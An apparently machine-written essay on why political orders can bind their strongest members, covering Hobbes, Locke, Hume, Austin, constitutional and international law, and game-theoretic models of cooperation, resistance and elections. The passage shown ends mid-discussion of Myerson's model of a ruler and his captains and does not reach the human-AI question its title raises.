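# Anarchy and hierarchy: why some political orders bind their strongest members, and whether an order of humans and AIs could

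## What do anarchy and hierarchy mean, and what does it take to bind the strongest?

Political order depends on powerful people obeying rules they have the means to break. In a constitutional state, a court without soldiers can order a president who commands an army to release a prisoner, and the president usually complies. Between states, no court or government is strong enough to compel a great power, yet great powers keep many of their agreements. Political scientists, lawyers and philosophers have long asked why the powerful obey and when they stop.

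Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, a law review article on why constitutions work, borrows a blunt version of the question from the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson: why do "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels"? A review of the article in Jotwell, an online law journal, notes that American presidents do not extend their own terms, jail all their opponents or rule by decree. Levinson points out that the usual explanation, that the courts would stop them, doesn't explain why anyone with an army listens to a court. The same puzzle applies to the presidency itself, which exists only because a great many people agree that there is such an office, who holds it and what its holder may do. Groups who lose out under that arrangement could in principle replace it with a military dictatorship.

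### Anarchy is not chaos

The standard terms come from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who classified political systems in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) by how their members are related. In a hierarchic system, such as a state, some members have the right to command and others have a duty to obey. In an anarchic system, such as the world of states, no member has a right to command or a duty to obey. A system counts as hierarchic if some authority can command and punish the rest, and as anarchic if no authority above the members can enforce rules against them.

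Neither "anarchy" nor "hierarchy" describes how violent a place is. Norway and Sweden have no common government but have not fought each other since 1814. Waltz observed that the most destructive wars of the century after Napoleon's defeat took place inside states, including China's Taiping Rebellion, which by some estimates killed 20 million people.

Calling an order anarchic or hierarchic also doesn't tell us who is strong in it. Waltz treated states as alike in function but vastly unequal in capability, and the strongest of them still has no right to command the others. Inside a state, the actor no other single actor can defeat may be a general rather than the head of government. Helal (2019), in *Anarchy, ordering principles and the constitutive regime of the international system*, complains that Waltz never explained why such differences in capability have not turned into authority over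 the whole system. Helal also thinks scholars rely too heavily on the word "anarchy". On this view, an anarchic system has plenty of authority, spread among equals, and rests on shared rules about who counts as a member and how members make law.

The contrast between the two kinds of order is also weaker at the top. An ordinary citizen sees the state as a hierarchy, but whoever controls the state has nobody above them, like a great power among states. Levinson, in *Personal Morality and Political Justice*, a chapter of *Law for Leviathan*, groups constitutional law with international law because both try to impose law on the state without a super-state to enforce it. Lawyers have doubted for centuries whether international law can work without such an enforcer. They have seldom raised the same doubt about constitutions, although Thomas Hobbes did in 1651.

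### What counts as binding

When two merchants sign a contract, a court and its bailiffs can enforce it. This is third-party enforcement, in which someone outside the dispute is strong enough to punish either side. It works well for merchants but is of little use against the strongest member of an order, because by definition no single outsider can defeat that member.

The remaining option is a self-enforcing arrangement, a set of rules that each party follows because it would be worse off breaking them, given what the others will do. Levinson argues that any effective constitution has to be self-enforcing in some sense, with or without judges. The political scientist James Fearon writes in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* that for a democracy to be self-enforcing, those who control the government must want to hold regular, competitive elections, and all parties must be willing to accept the results.

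Rules can bind actors who only follow their own interests. A rule binds an actor when it changes what the actor does, against what the actor would otherwise have preferred at the time. A rule requiring elections binds a ruler who would like to cancel one but holds it because cancelling would start a revolt. The ruler obeys out of self-interest, but obeying is in the ruler's interest because of the rule and what other people will do if the ruler breaks it.

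Obedience often doesn't show that a rule binds. A landlocked country that honours a ban on battleships shows nothing about the strength of the ban, and a president who retires after two terms because a third campaign would have been hopeless shows very little about term limits. A high rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence unless we know how much those who complied gave up. For this reason, Levinson chooses cases in which a popular president and most of the country believe that a war or a rescue of the financial system is vital, but the constitution forbids it. Presidents have sometimes broken or rewritten the rules in such emergencies, but it is harder to explain why they don't do so every time the rules become inconvenient. The record can also understate restraint, since a ruler who never attempts a coup, knowing that it would fail, leaves no visible sign of having been restrained.

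### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

We can use game theory to calculate when obeying is in someone's interest. Its standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to cheat. If both cooperate, each gets a reward R. If both cheat, each gets P. If only one cheats, the cheater gets T (for temptation) and the victim gets S. The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S.

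Take T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Cheating brings a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Both players therefore cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual cheating is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing course alone. The idea is much older than the mathematics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) quotes David Hume on two farmers who each need help with a harvest and both lose their crops because neither trusts the other to return the favour.

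Repetition can sustain cooperation, because a player can answer cheating today by refusing to cooperate tomorrow. The strength of that threat depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies any payoff that comes one round later. A low δ can mean that the player is impatient or that the relationship may well end before the next round, and the mathematics is nearly the same either way. In theory, the threat fails if everyone knows in advance which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both players cheat in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they cheat in that one too, and so on back to the first round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real people mostly ignore this logic until the final few rounds.

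Now suppose each player uses the harshest threat available: cooperate until the other cheats once, then never cooperate again. A player who always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who cheats gets T now and P in every round afterwards, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is the better choice when the first sum is at least as large as the second, and rearranging gives

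δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a player gains immediately by cheating. The denominator is the difference between the temptation payoff and the payoff after cooperation has ended. With the numbers above, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is the chance that the relationship continues, a player needs to expect at least two rounds on average, counting the present one.

### Why the strongest member is the hard case

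Retaliation hurts some players more than others. A small country that loses its main trading partner may be ruined, while the partner is barely affected. In the model, this means the strong player's P is close to R, so it loses little when cooperation ends. With T fixed at 5 and R at 3, the threshold changes with P as follows.

| Strong player's payoff after cooperation ends (P) | Loss in each later round (R − P) | Discount factor needed |
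|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 (no patience is enough) |

At P = 2.9, honesty is the better choice for the strong player only if it expects the game to last at least 21 rounds on average. At P = 3, retaliation doesn't hurt the strong player, so cheating is better however long it expects the game to last. Strength can also raise T, since a powerful cheat can take more. With T = 10 and P = 2.9, the threshold is nearly 0.99.

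The two players in the dilemma can have different payoffs and therefore different thresholds, and cooperation in every round requires each to meet its own. If a weak player with P = 1 faces a strong one with P = 2.9, and both have a discount factor of 0.8, the weak player would keep the bargain but the strong player would not. The weak player can work this out, so both cheat from the start. The strong player loses 0.1 a round as a result, while the weak player loses 2 and has no threat that could prevent it.

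But it can offer better terms. If the bargain shifts half a unit of reward from the weak player to the strong one, so that cooperation gives the strong player 3.5 and the weak player 2.5, the strong player's threshold falls to about 0.71. The weak player's rises to about 0.63, so a discount factor of 0.8 is now enough for both. Rules can bind a very strong member under these conditions, but they will tend to favour it.

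People cooperate much more often in experiments when the formula's condition is met, but about half still cheat in the opening round. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled laboratory data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and about 157,000 choices. A random draw after each round decided whether the game continued. By the seventh game, when subjects had some experience, about 49% cooperated in the opening round when δ was at or above the threshold, compared with about 14% when it was below.

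One reason is that permanent cheating remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, because a player who expects the other to cheat should cheat too. Above the threshold, the repeated dilemma therefore becomes something like a coordination game, in which each player wants to match the other but has to guess what the other will do, as when drivers choose which side of the road to use. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that behaviour also depends on how much a player loses by being the only cooperator, which the formula leaves out. They therefore looked at a stricter threshold, at which cooperation is worthwhile even if the other player is as likely to be a habitual cheat as a conditional cooperator. In the example with P = 1 this threshold is 0.6 instead of 0.5, and for the strong player with P = 2.9 it is 0.98. Even in games that met the stricter test, only about 56% of experienced subjects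 cooperated. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derives a separate critical discount factor for players who can communicate before they choose, and reports that it helped predict their choices in the laboratory.

Those experiments mostly paired equals. In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) gave 120 students unequal power to punish each other. In each round, two players chose how long to cooperate, up to five seconds. Both earned one unit for every second they both cooperated, and whoever stopped first took a bonus of six. Either could then pay one unit to punish the other, which took one unit from the target if the punisher was weak and six if the punisher was strong. A player who stopped one second before a fully cooperative partner earned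 10 units, instead of 8 for cooperating to the end. Punishment by a weak partner reduced the 10 to 9, so cheating was still profitable, but punishment by a strong partner reduced it to 4.

As the theory would suggest, strong players cooperated less with weak partners than with strong ones. Weak players also cooperated more when their partner was strong. But when a strong player was paired with a weak one, the two cooperated about equally, and actual punishment by strong players did not make their partners more cooperative. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, had already found the same with an all-or-nothing choice, and there punishment sometimes provoked retaliation. Perhaps the threat of punishment influences behavior before anyone carries it out, though students playing for two pence a unit are in a very different position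 from presidents and great powers.

In larger groups, the weak might also combine. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, stresses that cooperation then depends on what people know about one another's conduct and which punishments are feasible. Inequality has mixed effects. *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* reports earlier findings that, in repeated games where members contribute to a common pot, extreme inequality prevents cooperation, while slight inequality in what members have to give can help if they also differ in other ways. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, found that inequality can raise a group's total payoff when returns grow in proportion to contributions, but lowers it when the group must reach a threshold to get any return.

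Combining against the strong player with P = 2.9 may not restrain it. Suppose it has ten weak partners, each able to reduce its payoff by only 0.1 a round, and all ten retaliate if it cheats any one of them. Cheating one partner now gains it 2 and loses it 1 in every later round, so the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.67. But the strong player can cheat all ten at once and gain 20 for the same later losses, which returns the threshold to 0.95. Greater numbers help when joint action can do something that separate retaliation cannot, such as removing a ruler. In the model in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, citizens can unseat a ruler only if enough of them rebel, and each has only a private sign of how the government is performing, such as their own welfare. They have to coordinate on when to rebel, and if the signs are unreliable, the threat keeps the ruler honest only if some wasteful rebellions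 occur.

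## Who enforces the rules against the enforcer?

Revolt is a destructive way to hold a ruler to the rules, and it requires many people to act together. A simpler way to enforce ordinary agreements is to appoint an enforcer stronger than any of the parties. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, writing just after the civil wars of the 1640s, made the best-known case for doing this. He also concluded that nobody could bind the enforcer, and writers on constitutions have been trying to answer him ever since.

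### Hobbes's argument

Hobbes (1651), in *Leviathan*, begins with people who have no government. They are roughly equal in that the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others. Nobody is strong enough to feel safe, so each has a reason to attack first. Hobbes calls this state of nature a war of everyone against everyone, even when nobody is fighting.

All of them would gain if everyone gave up the right to attack, but somebody has to go first. Hobbes calls an agreement a "covenant" when at least one side performs later and the other has to trust it. Without a government, he argues, any reasonable suspicion makes such an agreement void, because whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy". He considers two motives that might still hold people to their word. One is pride in not needing to break it, which he thinks is too rare to rely on. The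 other is fear, which works only if some power can threaten a punishment greater than the gain from cheating, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words". In the notation of the prisoner's dilemma, the penalty has to exceed T − R. Keeping faith with an honest partner is then the better choice even if the two never meet again, so Hobbes doesn't need the repeated game.

To create an enforcer, Hobbes has every person covenant with every other to obey one man or one assembly, the sovereign. The sovereign promises nothing in return. Hobbes gives two reasons for leaving him out of the agreement. First, before there is a sovereign, the people are only a crowd, and nobody can make a contract with a crowd. Second, if the sovereign had made a separate promise to each person, nobody could decide whether he had kept it. If one subject said he had broken it and another said he hadn't, they would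 have to fight it out. The sovereign can't bind himself by passing a law either, since he can repeal it whenever he likes.

Hobbes argued that subjects who put the law above the sovereign only create a new sovereign. They need a judge to say when the ruler has broken the law and a force able to punish him. Whoever commands that force is now the strongest person in the country and so the real sovereign. The subjects then need another power to restrain him, and another to restrain that one, until the state collapses. To avoid this regress, Hobbes accepted a sovereign whom no one could lawfully punish. Such a ruler might treat people badly, but Hobbes thought that even the worst government did less harm than a civil war.

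The regress follows only if each enforcer has to be restrained by a stronger one above it. Parties can also restrain one another in a circle. A general may be stronger than any minister and still depend on colonels, who depend on soldiers, who depend on the ministry for their pay. Hobbes's starting point allows for something similar, because if the weakest can kill the strongest by joining with others, subjects can do the same to a sovereign. He would presumably have replied that such an alliance is either a new sovereign or the beginning of a civil war.

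### Lions and opinion

John Locke thought that this bargain protected people from a lesser danger by exposing them to a greater one. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he mocked the idea that people would take care to avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. He added that one man who commands a hundred thousand others is a worse threat than a hundred thousand men acting separately. Because no judge has authority over both an absolute ruler and his subjects, Locke held that they are still in the state of nature with him, and in more danger because he has an army.

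Yet Locke offered no higher enforcer. If a ruler betrays his trust, the people must judge for themselves, and if he rejects their judgment they can only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means taking up arms. Locke expected them to do so rarely, after a long series of abuses. He and Hobbes agree that the last resort against a ruler is force, but disagree about whether people are safer if they keep the right to use it.

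David Hume explained why rulers must take that resort seriously. In his essay *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), he observed that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have nothing but opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". This opinion includes beliefs about interest, such as that the existing government is about as useful as any that could easily replace it, and beliefs about right, such as that these particular people are entitled to rule.

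On Hume's account there is no ultimate enforcer, since the person whom everyone obeys is strong only because they obey. This removes the regress but doesn't explain why constitutions restrain some rulers. Hume said his maxim held for the most despotic governments as well as the freest, so a tyrant depends on opinion as much as a president does. The difference must be in what people think they should do when a ruler breaks a particular rule, and whether they expect others to do it too. The political scientist Barry Weingast later built a model of constitutions around this coordination problem.

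### Austin's definition

Lawyers inherited the English jurist John Austin's version of Hobbes's conclusion. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), Austin defined law as a sovereign's command backed by a threat of punishment. The sovereign is the person or body whom most of a society habitually obeys and who habitually obeys nobody else. So no law can apply to the sovereign, because nobody can command it. Austin called supreme power limited by law "a flat contradiction in terms", as quoted in *Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson, Harvard Law Review, 2009).

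Under Austin's definition, international law isn't law proper because no sovereign commands the other sovereigns, and constitutional law isn't because its commands are aimed at the sovereign itself. He classed both as "positive morality", meaning rules that people uphold through disapproval and hostility. He did think such rules could have an effect, since a state that breaks international law has to fear provoking the others. A rule can bind a ruler whether or not we call it law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later argued that constitutional and international law are established practices that Austin's theory can't accommodate, and that this was reason enough to drop the unlimited sovereign from the theory of law.

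### Law for states

Goldsmith and Levinson set out to revive Austin's grouping of constitutional law with international law. Critics of international law complain that it has no legislature to settle what the rules are, that it binds only states that have consented, and that nobody can make a powerful state comply. Goldsmith and Levinson argue that the same is true of constitutional law. Courts don't solve the enforcement problem, because they are part of the government they are supposed to restrain. In the United States, even the marshals who carry out federal court orders work for the Department of Justice, which answers to the president.

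In 1788, before there was a federal court to rely on, James Madison, one of the main designers of the American constitution, wrote to Thomas Jefferson that majorities in every state had repeatedly violated their bills of rights, which he called "parchment barriers". The majority held the real power, so nothing stronger could restrain it. Madison wanted instead to give the officials of each branch a personal motive to defend their own powers against the other branches. Goldsmith and Levinson note that not all of this worked as he had hoped, but they still think he was right that if nobody stands above a government, its parts have to enforce the rules against one another. They conclude that it is more useful to distinguish law for states, which includes constitutions and treaties, from the ordinary law that states run, such as contract and criminal law.

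Sceptics about treaties say that states mostly promise to do what they would have done anyway, and Goldsmith and Levinson find grounds for the same suspicion about constitutional law. The US Supreme Court has seldom opposed a policy that a united national majority wanted. When it struck down parts of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s, the backlash nearly destroyed the Court. Most of its major interventions have imposed a national consensus on regions that disagreed. After Arkansas resisted the Court's ruling against school segregation, President Eisenhower sent paratroopers to Little Rock in 1957. The Court relied on the president's troops to enforce its ruling and could not have used them against him.

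A few cases are harder to explain away. California has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming but tolerates the same two seats in the Senate. National majorities have put up with a ban on prayer in public schools, though prayer continued in some places. Goldsmith and Levinson explain such cases with ideas from international relations. Realists in that field doubt that rules change what powerful states do, while institutionalists argue that repeated dealings can make inconvenient rules worth keeping. For example, a party in power may leave its opponents free to speak because it expects to be in opposition one day.

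The line Goldsmith and Levinson draw between branches of law is blurry. A federal judge can have a county sheriff jailed for defying a constitutional ruling, which is enforcement from above, while a drug cartel may be too strong for a weak state to punish under its criminal law. They quote the international lawyer J. L. Brierly, who observed that domestic law copes with individuals because they are weak and society is strong, but has more trouble once people combine into factions. Whether a rule has an enforcer above it seems to depend more on how much force the rule-breaker commands than on the branch of law. Constitutional law most closely resembles international law when it has to bind a president or a dominant majority.

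### Courts at home and abroad

Staton and Moore (2010), in *Judicial Power in Domestic and International Politics*, make the parallel argument about courts. Political scientists had long assumed that national courts work under hierarchy and international courts under anarchy. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman, for instance, held that domestic courts have the state's coercion behind them and international tribunals don't. Staton and Moore accept this for a dispute between two citizens, but they write that "the state does not contract under the shadow of anything". When the government is the defendant and loses, it has to carry out the judgment against itself.

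They define a powerful court as one that is both autonomous and effective, meaning that its judges decide as they think right and the government obeys even when it would rather not. A court that always sides with the government has no power, even though the government always complies with its rulings.

National and supranational courts have tried to gain power in similar ways. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the US Supreme Court claimed the authority to strike down federal laws in a case whose immediate result suited the government. The European Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, often announced a new principle in one case but found a reason not to apply it until a later one. By the time the principle worked against governments' interests, they had already accepted it.

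The political scientist Karen Alter argues that the European court also drew strength from national courts, because governments willing to ignore judges in Luxembourg were reluctant to ignore their own. Staton and Moore point out that this only moves the problem to the national courts. Germany's Constitutional Court has no army either, and research by Georg Vanberg suggests that politicians obey it mainly when the public supports the court and can see whether they have complied. After the court ruled against crucifixes in classrooms, some Bavarian schools apparently put them up in rooms that had never had any. If the European court relies on the German court, which relies on German voters, the chain of enforcers ends with the public, about where Hume said it would.

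Staton and Moore show that domestic and international courts face the same problem, but one kind may still solve it more often. They knew of no systematic data comparing compliance with the two, and the anecdotes go both ways. The United States openly defied the International Court of Justice over the mining of Nicaragua's harbours. But they thought it would be harder for a German government to ignore the European court than for Venezuela's president at the time to ignore his own supreme court.

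### What remains different inside a state

Goldsmith and Levinson allow that restraint may be harder to achieve between states than within them, for reasons other than the lack of an enforcer. The more the parties' interests and values differ, the harder it is for them to agree on what counts as a violation and to respond together. People within one country usually have more in common than the populations of the world do, though this varies by issue. States share a strong interest in trade, while citizens of one country can be bitterly divided over the redistribution of wealth. Goldsmith and Levinson add that the number of parties probably matters too, but it is less clear whether this makes restraint easier within states or between them. There are fewer than 200 states, while a large country has many millions of citizens, so a domestic order has fewer parties only if we count organised groups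 whose cooperation the rules need, such as political parties and the branches of government, instead of individual citizens.

Established courts are another advantage, because a ruling that the government has broken a rule can serve as a focal point that lets many separate people know at once that it is time to object. This helps only while people treat the court's rulings as final, which is now being tested in the United States. *To Keep Government Generally Within the Bounds of Law* (Crocker 2026) introduces a set of essays on American courts under President Trump. In one of them, William Baude, Samuel Bray and Marin Levy cite evidence that the executive branch has ignored judgments, accused judges of invented wrongdoing and tacitly encouraged retaliation against them. The Supreme Court has still ruled against the administration in notable cases, including on tariffs and on deploying the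 National Guard in Illinois. It has also barred lower courts from issuing universal injunctions, which block a policy for everyone, not only the people who sued.

In another of the essays, Curtis Bradley and Neil Siegel describe how the Supreme Court has survived earlier conflicts by delaying decisions, ruling narrowly and choosing remedies that avoid a confrontation. They argue that these retreats made the Court stronger in the long run. They may be right, but the retreats also make it hard to tell from the record how willing presidents are to obey the courts, because cautious judges may not have issued the orders a president would have defied. Crocker would judge the system by whether its remedies deter enough violations to keep the government generally lawful, a standard the system can meet even if some violations go unpunished.

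In 2009 Goldsmith and Levinson declined to say how far international or constitutional law constrains the powerful. In *Law for Leviathan* (2024), Levinson now argues that Hobbes was wrong to think states can't be subject to law, but right that it can't be the kind of law that states impose on ordinary people. He still takes the sceptics seriously, and cites a statement by President Obama's chief counter-terrorism adviser that the administration had never found a case in which its legal authorities stopped it from doing what it thought best for the country.

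The book also focuses more on what the state is. Levinson suggests that we think of it as a technology, like artificial intelligence or nuclear power, that brings great benefits and a risk of catastrophe, rather than as a giant person who must obey. People can make rules about how to use such a technology, choose and supervise its users, or keep it from becoming too powerful. Limiting the state's power avoids the regress, since nobody has to restrain a power that doesn't exist, but a weak state also does less for its people. In *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, a review of the book, Hakimi (2025) doubts that the trade-off is so simple. The United States divided authority among its branches from the start and still became one of the most powerful states in the world.

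Hakimi's main objection is that Levinson, like Hobbes, treats law as working only when it controls people, and so confuses authority with coercion. When a judge sends a defendant to jail, a bailiff puts on the handcuffs, because the bailiff accepts that the judge may decide whom to cuff. On Hakimi's account, other people grant authority and can refuse it. Her claim that authority never really controls anyone goes too far for the present question, because a constitution restrains a ruler only if it changes what the ruler does. But the bailiff example does show why an order from the top may fail, since a president's coercive power consists largely of other people's willingness to carry out orders.

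Great powers also depend on their officials, and a soldier can refuse to take part in an illegal invasion. But the weaker state under attack has no say over the invader's army. Inside a country, by contrast, the soldiers and police who would have to carry out an unconstitutional order live under that constitution themselves, and their families may be among the victims. International law gains some of this protection when a country writes a treaty into its domestic law, because its own officials then apply the treaty as part of their work.

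Refusal has limits because a ruler can replace the people who refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy, but the next official in line dismissed Cox that evening. The public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new special prosecutor within two weeks, and he resigned the following August.

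## How can a constitution restrain a ruler who commands the army?

Most of the people who protested Cox's dismissal had lost nothing by it. Constitutions depend on protests like these. If each group of citizens objects only when the ruler harms that group, the ruler can deal with the groups one at a time, and the army never has to face the whole country. Weingast (1997) models this danger in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*. He treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens in different positions, and argues that a stable democracy has to be self-enforcing.

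### Divide and rule

The model has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first and can violate the rights of both groups, one, or neither. Each group then decides whether to resist, without knowing the other's choice. Resisting brings losses, and it defeats the ruler only if both groups do it.

In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, an experimental study of the model, Cason and Mui (2012) use convenient numbers. The victim of a violation loses 6, but the ruler gains only 3 because the other half is wasted. A ruler who singles out one group passes 1 of the 3 to the other group to keep it quiet. Suppose each group that attempts resistance loses 1 by doing so, which fits the results Cason and Mui report.

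Suppose the ruler robs A and pays B. The table shows what each group gains or loses compared with living under a ruler who respects both.

| | B gives way | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | A −6, B +1 | A −6, B 0 |
| A resists | A −7, B +1 | A −1, B −1 |

B does better by giving way, whatever A does. A can work this out and gives way too, because resisting alone would increase its loss from 6 to 7. The ruler keeps 2 and the country as a whole is 3 worse off. A promise from B to resist wouldn't help, because B would gain by breaking it. The bribe isn't essential either, because even if the ruler paid B nothing, B would save the cost of resisting by staying out.

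The ruler could instead rob both groups and keep all 6. Each group then loses 6 if both give way but only 1 if both resist, so each has a reason to resist if it expects the other to. But both may give way, because each may expect the other to. Robbing both is therefore risky for the ruler, while robbing one and paying the other is safe if the game is played once by people who care only about their own payoffs.

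### Why B might defend A

If the same ruler and groups meet repeatedly, B has to think about whom the ruler will rob next. Weingast supposes that the groups defend each other until either one fails to resist a violation. After that, neither defends the other, and the ruler robs them both.

If B keeps quiet, it gets the bribe of 1 and avoids losing 1 by resisting, so it gains 2 in the present round but loses 6 in every later round. As in the prisoner's dilemma, for B to resist, its discount factor must be at least the immediate gain divided by the sum of that gain and the loss in each later round. Here this is 2/(2 + 6), or 1/4, the threshold Cason and Mui also give. If both groups are at least this patient and each expects the other to resist, the ruler expects to lose and leaves both alone.

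This is a low threshold, and a larger bribe doesn't raise it much. If the ruler gave B all 3 units taken from A, the threshold would be 0.4, and the ruler would keep none of them. A more dangerous army raises the threshold more. If B lost 10 units by resisting instead of 1, B would need a discount factor of about 0.65.

B's beliefs about its own future matter even more. B defends A because it expects to suffer later if it doesn't. If B is, for example, the ruler's home region and is confident that the ruler will never turn on it, B gains 1 in every round by keeping quiet, and no amount of patience will make it resist. Cason and Mui point out that permanent divide and rule is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

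They also object that Weingast considered only how repetition helps the citizens. The ruler can use it too, by making B the next victim if B defends A. B then has to defend A in the hope that A, a group it may not trust, will later defend B.

To see which effect was stronger, Cason and Mui had students play the game in groups of three, one as the ruler and two as citizens. When the groups were reshuffled every round, rulers violated someone's rights in 92.5% of the later rounds. The figure was 67.4% when the same three stayed together for 50 rounds, and 79.8% when they stayed together for eight. Groups that ended at random, after eight rounds on average, did not have reliably fewer violations than the reshuffled groups.

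Rulers turned on citizens who defended others. Among the eight-round games where violations continued most of the time, nine began with only the bribed citizen resisting the first violation. In eight of those nine, the ruler made that citizen the next victim. In another version, the experimenters changed the citizens' labels every round so that the ruler couldn't tell who had resisted, and resistance by bribed citizens rose from about 13% to 30%. This is good evidence that fear of becoming the next victim had kept many of them from resisting.

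Violations also fell when each citizen could send the other a private, nonbinding message saying whether they intended to resist. The rate dropped to about 75% among strangers and to less than 45% among groups of three that stayed together. These rates are still high compared with the equilibrium Weingast described, in which there are no violations. The experiment can't show how often citizens would resist an army, but the students had trouble defending each other even when resisting risked only a few dollars and nobody could be hurt.

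### What a written rule adds

Two groups can promise to defend each other only if they agree on what counts as an attack. The model assumes this agreement. In a real country, A may regard a new land tax as robbery while B thinks it is long overdue. If B then fails to resist, A may conclude that B has broken its promise, and the arrangement breaks down over a misunderstanding.

A constitution can reduce this risk by naming in advance the acts that everyone will treat as violations. The exact line may be somewhat arbitrary. Two terms are not obviously better than three for a president, but once a country has settled on two, everyone can recognise a third as a violation and knows that everyone else can too. The rule becomes a focal point, which changes what each group expects the other to do without changing the payoffs in the table.

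On this account, a text has no effect if the groups don't expect each other to act on it, which would explain why Madison's "parchment barriers" failed when majorities ignored them. A precise rule coordinates people better than a vague one, since a ban on "excessive" punishment leaves each group to guess what the other will find excessive. But a precise rule is easier to evade. A president who can't serve a third term may install a loyal successor and keep governing through them.

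The groups must also first agree on what limits to set on the ruler, which is hard if they have been enemies. Weingast (2005) observes in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often come out of crises, and England's Glorious Revolution is one of his main examples.

Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, apply similar reasoning to the officials whom a ruler orders to carry out abuses. An official is more likely to refuse an order like Nixon's to dismiss Cox if colleagues will refuse too, since the ruler can't easily replace all of them. Dragu and Polborn argue that human rights laws can help officials predict one another's behaviour if everyone knows the gist of these laws and knows that everyone else does. Publicising the law could therefore make a government more likely to obey it.

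### Why losers accept elections

An election can require a ruler to hand the army over to an opponent. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that losers accept this when they expect to do better by competing again than by fighting. They are out of office for a term, but they may win the next election.

The value of accepting defeat depends on a party's chances of winning later elections. Suppose a party values each term in office at 1 and each term out of office at 0, and has a discount factor of 0.8 from one term to the next. If it has an even chance of winning every future election, accepting defeat is worth 2. Permanent power would be worth 5, so an even chance of seizing it by force is worth 2.5, minus the harm the party would suffer in the fight. The party will therefore accept defeat if that harm is at least half the value of a term in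 office. The table gives this threshold for other chances.

| Chance of winning each later election | Chance of winning a fight | Cost of fighting needed for the party to accept defeat |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 50% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 90% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 90% | 4.1 |

A party that loses an election is dangerous if it has little hope of returning to office or has the army on its side. A constitution can give a permanent minority a veto, a share of posts or control of a region, so that it has less to lose in a national election. A party that would easily win a fight is harder for a constitution to restrain.

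The argument also has a gap, because the loser's patience depends on another election, which the winner, who now has the army, may prefer to cancel. Fearon addresses this problem in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*. In his model, citizens have to rebel together, but each can judge when to do so only from their own experience.

Fearon argues that elections can solve the coordination problem. Everyone knows when the next one is due, so if the ruler cancels it or openly ignores the result, all citizens see this at once and can treat it as the signal to rebel. Voting also combines what millions of people have separately observed about the government, and it does much less damage than a revolt.

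The threat is weaker when cheating is harder to see. A ruler may remove some opponents from the electoral roll, harass newspapers and add a few votes in remote districts. Citizens may suspect fraud without knowing whether enough other people suspect it too, and they can't find out from a narrow official victory. They need parties, election observers or journalists who can detect the fraud and convince people on both sides that it happened. If only the loser's supporters believe the evidence, the ruler again faces only part of the country.

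### Why a ruler keeps faith with supporters

Unarmed citizens may be unable to defeat an army even if they all rebel. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, looks instead at the captains who lead the ruler's troops. The captains fight because they expect a reward, but after the victory the ruler can save money by not paying them. Captains who foresee this won't fight, so a leader nobody can punish will have trouble coming to power.

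In Myerson's model, the ruler of an island collects a steady income and has to defeat challengers who arrive at random. A ruler with n captains beats a challenger with m captains with probability

p = nˢ/(nˢ + mˢ),

where s measures how much a larger force counts for. Each battle costs a captain c. To make the battle worth fighting, the ruler must promise each captain an income of at least

c(ρ + λ)/p,

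where λ is the average number of challengers a year and ρ is the annual rate at which people discount the future. Captains want more if they are likely to lose, because then they will probably never collect their pay.

Myerson works through an example in which the island's income is 90 a year and a challenger arrives every five years on average. The discount rate ρ is 0.05, the cost c to a captain of fighting a battle is 5, and s, which sets how strongly numbers affect the odds of winning, is 1.5. If both sides have 30 captains, each captain needs 2.5 a year to be willing to fight, so the ruler pays out 75 and keeps 15. After allowing for discounting and the risk of losing a battle, this position is worth 100 to the ruler.

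Now suppose the ruler stops paying. The captains can't respond until the next challenger arrives, when they all stay at home and the ruler falls. Until then the ruler keeps the full 90 a year, which is worth 90/(0.05 + 0.2), or 360. The threat to desert is therefore too weak to make the ruler keep paying, even if every captain carries it out.

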